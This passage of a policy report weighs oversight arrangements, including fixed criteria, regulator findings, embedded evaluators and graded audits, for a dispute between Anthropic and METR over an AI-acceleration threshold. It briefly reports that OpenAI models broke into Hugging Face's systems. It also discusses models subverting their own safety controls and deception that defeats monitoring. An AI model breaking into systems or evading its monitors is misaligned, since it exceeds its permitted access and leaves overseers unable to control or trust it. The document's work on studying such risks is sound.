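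This arrangement suits internal use better than the others do, because the British committees advise on how to run a plant rather than whether to sell a product. It could have covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. A regulator that had read METR's view of the overall risk would probably have let the work continue, perhaps on condition that Anthropic bring forward its security measures.

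### A criterion fixed before testing

Anthropic's policy set the figure of two but did not specify the index, the statistical method or the certainty required. The NRC would have settled these in the licence. METR's October estimates, although they describe later models than the July ones, show how much depends on the choice:

| Rule that Anthropic could have fixed in advance | METR's October figure | Crossed? |
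|---|---|---|
| The central estimate is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The confidence interval includes 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes |
| The whole confidence interval is above 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | No |
| At least one reasonable assumption about task difficulty gives 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes |
| Every reasonable assumption gives 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 | No |

Any of these rules would have settled the argument over what "crossed" means. Choosing among them is partly a judgment about which mistake is worse, and a threshold meant as an early warning should probably tolerate some false alarms.

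A criterion could instead measure how much faster researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the rate of progress would require. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which is three years' normal progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra allows for two to three times the normal rate.

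Better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two inputs matter equally, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new discovery is harder to make. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would meet a tenfold criterion, but it came from informal polls. The February report rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

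Fixing the criterion would also have prevented the rewording on July 8. The NRC took 46 and 63 days to approve two simple changes to the criteria at Vogtle. At that pace, it would have approved a request filed on July 8 no earlier than August 23, so the old, broader wording would have applied to the August 14 report. Outsiders could have commented on the change before it took effect.

Unlike an unmet criterion at Vogtle, a crossed threshold would not have stopped anything. Release and internal use would have continued, with more outside review and security work.

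### A finding by an authority, or by its delegate

If an authority had made the finding itself, its staff would have read the private report and run the unreleased models, which METR did not ask to do. They could have blocked a release, and internal use too if the law required permission for it. To rule by August, they would have had to be inside the company already. The public might have seen only the result, as with aircraft certification, where the evidence mostly stays between the FAA and the manufacturer.

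If the authority had delegated the finding, an Anthropic employee would have made it on the authority's behalf. This is close to what happened, since McCandlish was one of the two people who made the ruling. But the authority could have vetoed the appointment or taken the finding back. It could also have checked Anthropic's baseline and its use of staff surveys before delegating, as the FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots. The delegate would probably still have found that the threshold had not been crossed, and readers would have known less because they would not have had METR's published opinion.

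### What each arrangement requires

| Arrangement | What has to come first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public vote and documented reply | The developer's own decision | It binds nobody, and the developer already controls the evidence and the reply |
| Notice of rejected advice | A regulator | Someone has to be able to demand the papers and object before the company acts |
| Qualified opinion with a consequence | A law | A company can waive a penalty that it set for itself |
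| Authority's finding, kept or delegated | A law | Only a government can refuse permission or withdraw a delegated power |
| Criterion fixed before testing | Better tests | Reasonable analyses of the same scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 |

A developer could adopt some parts of the other arrangements on its own. Anthropic could promise not to reword a threshold shortly before applying it, and could state how certain it must be before ruling a threshold crossed. It could also publish an auditor's opinion that carries no penalty. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people, asks developers to leave evaluators full editorial control, never to make payment depend on the findings, and to embed several organisations with different expertise. It also asks them to let evaluators disclose where they disagree with each other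 and with staff. All of this needs only a contract, which the developer can decline to renew.

Most of the new and proposed AI laws would not have decided this dispute. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state designate evaluators but does not oblige developers to use them, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its own framework might well have passed the company, since the framework doesn't set a required level of certainty. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department.

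Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. The government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model that could cause at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. METR had called the risk low, so its finding would not have triggered government action. Early warning thresholds would be useless to the regulator under this bill because it could act only in an emergency.

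Better tests are needed before the threshold can be set as a fixed number. By August, models were scoring close to the maximum on Anthropic's most informative research tasks, so a fixed criterion based on those tasks couldn't detect further improvement. Harder tasks would help measure the speed of progress, but not how much of it is due to AI. To measure that, a developer could randomly withhold AI tools from some research projects and compare the results, although this would hinder some of its own work. An authority ruling on this threshold would also lack adequate tests, but it could already make findings on simpler matters, such as whether a safeguard is switched on.

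### Current proposals applied to the dispute

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) mostly proposes steps developers could begin at once. Evaluators would work inside a company continuously, with the same access as its own risk staff, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and how. At Anthropic that employee would most obviously be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had made the ruling that METR questioned, so escalation beyond that person matters more. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and, as the practice matures, to government if the company's own governance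 failed.

Charnock and colleagues want continuous access partly because short visits have been inadequate. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, they could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Kalkar and colleagues address the ambiguity in METR's verdict more directly. Under their arrangement, evaluators would record the question, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion before testing, and justify any later change. They would have chosen between "plausibly crossed" and "probably crossed" in July. Evaluators could also conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would gain nothing by withholding evidence. The company would respond in writing, the evaluators would retest any fix, and a separate panel would hear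 technical disputes. The oversight body would receive the full record, and the public would receive a structured statement of the result and its limits.

Under this plan, evaluators would judge whether a system meets a stated requirement but would not decide which risks call for government action. METR's opinion would be evidence for someone else's decision. This protects evaluators from the accusation that unelected experts are making policy, but it assumes there is someone other than the developer to make the decision.

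Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with an assurance level, so that readers know how much the auditor could check. They give the costs as loose estimates:

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What an auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to one system and limited documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
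| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, interviews and repeats of some company tests | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods nobody has yet thought of |

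METR's autumn assessment falls between the first two levels. METR drew on a great deal of internal data but could not rerun the company's own tests, as a level 2 auditor does. Readers would have learned this more quickly from a label than from METR's long account of its access. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 if companies invested soon. At that level someone other than the audited company would pay for the audit, and an overseer would receive the unredacted report and could inspect the auditor's work. Such an overseer could have read what Anthropic redacted and told the public whether it supported METR's conclusion. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, audit findings would also lapse when the facts behind them changed, so METR's opinion on July's models would not cover October's.

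Apollo Research would have evaluators try to verify or falsify the safety claims a developer makes. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make about a model's attempts to subvert its own or its successors' safety controls:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
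- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The third claim is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Anthropic's claim that progress had not doubled is much harder to refute because it concerns a rate that nobody can observe directly, and METR's evidence neither verified nor falsified it. Apollo's method is therefore better suited to disputes about what a model did than to disputes about how fast a company is moving. Failing to find a counterexample proves little unless the evaluators had a good chance of finding one.

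Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a pilot, now under way, in which six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI investigating four areas that match the claims. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Like the duty to disclose redactions, this permission places little burden on the developer and lets readers judge how far to trust the result.

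### Whether consequences soften the verdict

The main objection to giving verdicts consequences is that testers will soften them and developers will show testers less. Financial auditing gives some reason to worry, since Enron's auditors let large errors pass as immaterial. Nearly all published audit opinions are clean, but it isn't possible to tell from them how often this is because companies corrected their accounts, which is the rule's purpose.

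The Gujarat pollution experiment is more informative, because auditors became much stricter under the new rules for choosing, paying and checking them, while plants in both groups faced the same penalties. However, since the penalties didn't vary, the experiment can't show whether harsher ones would have made the assigned auditors more lenient.

The worry about openness is more serious for AI. A listed company that shuts out its auditor will have its accounts rejected, but Anthropic could have refused METR entirely. Anthropic gave METR more than METR expected when the verdict carried no consequence. If METR's opinion could have blocked a release, Anthropic would have had a reason to offer less, and no rule would have stopped it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assume the worst when a company withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors can. That works only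 if the company has to undergo the audit, so a duty to give access needs to come before any penalty for a bad result.

Legal consequences can also make a company more candid. Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The warning appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over material omissions from an S-1, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to include unwelcome facts. Three months of further progress could explain why this warning was stronger than the August statement, but the private August report already contained a similar doubt. A rule for risk reports could copy securities law by penalising a developer for leaving out such an estimate, whatever the estimate was.
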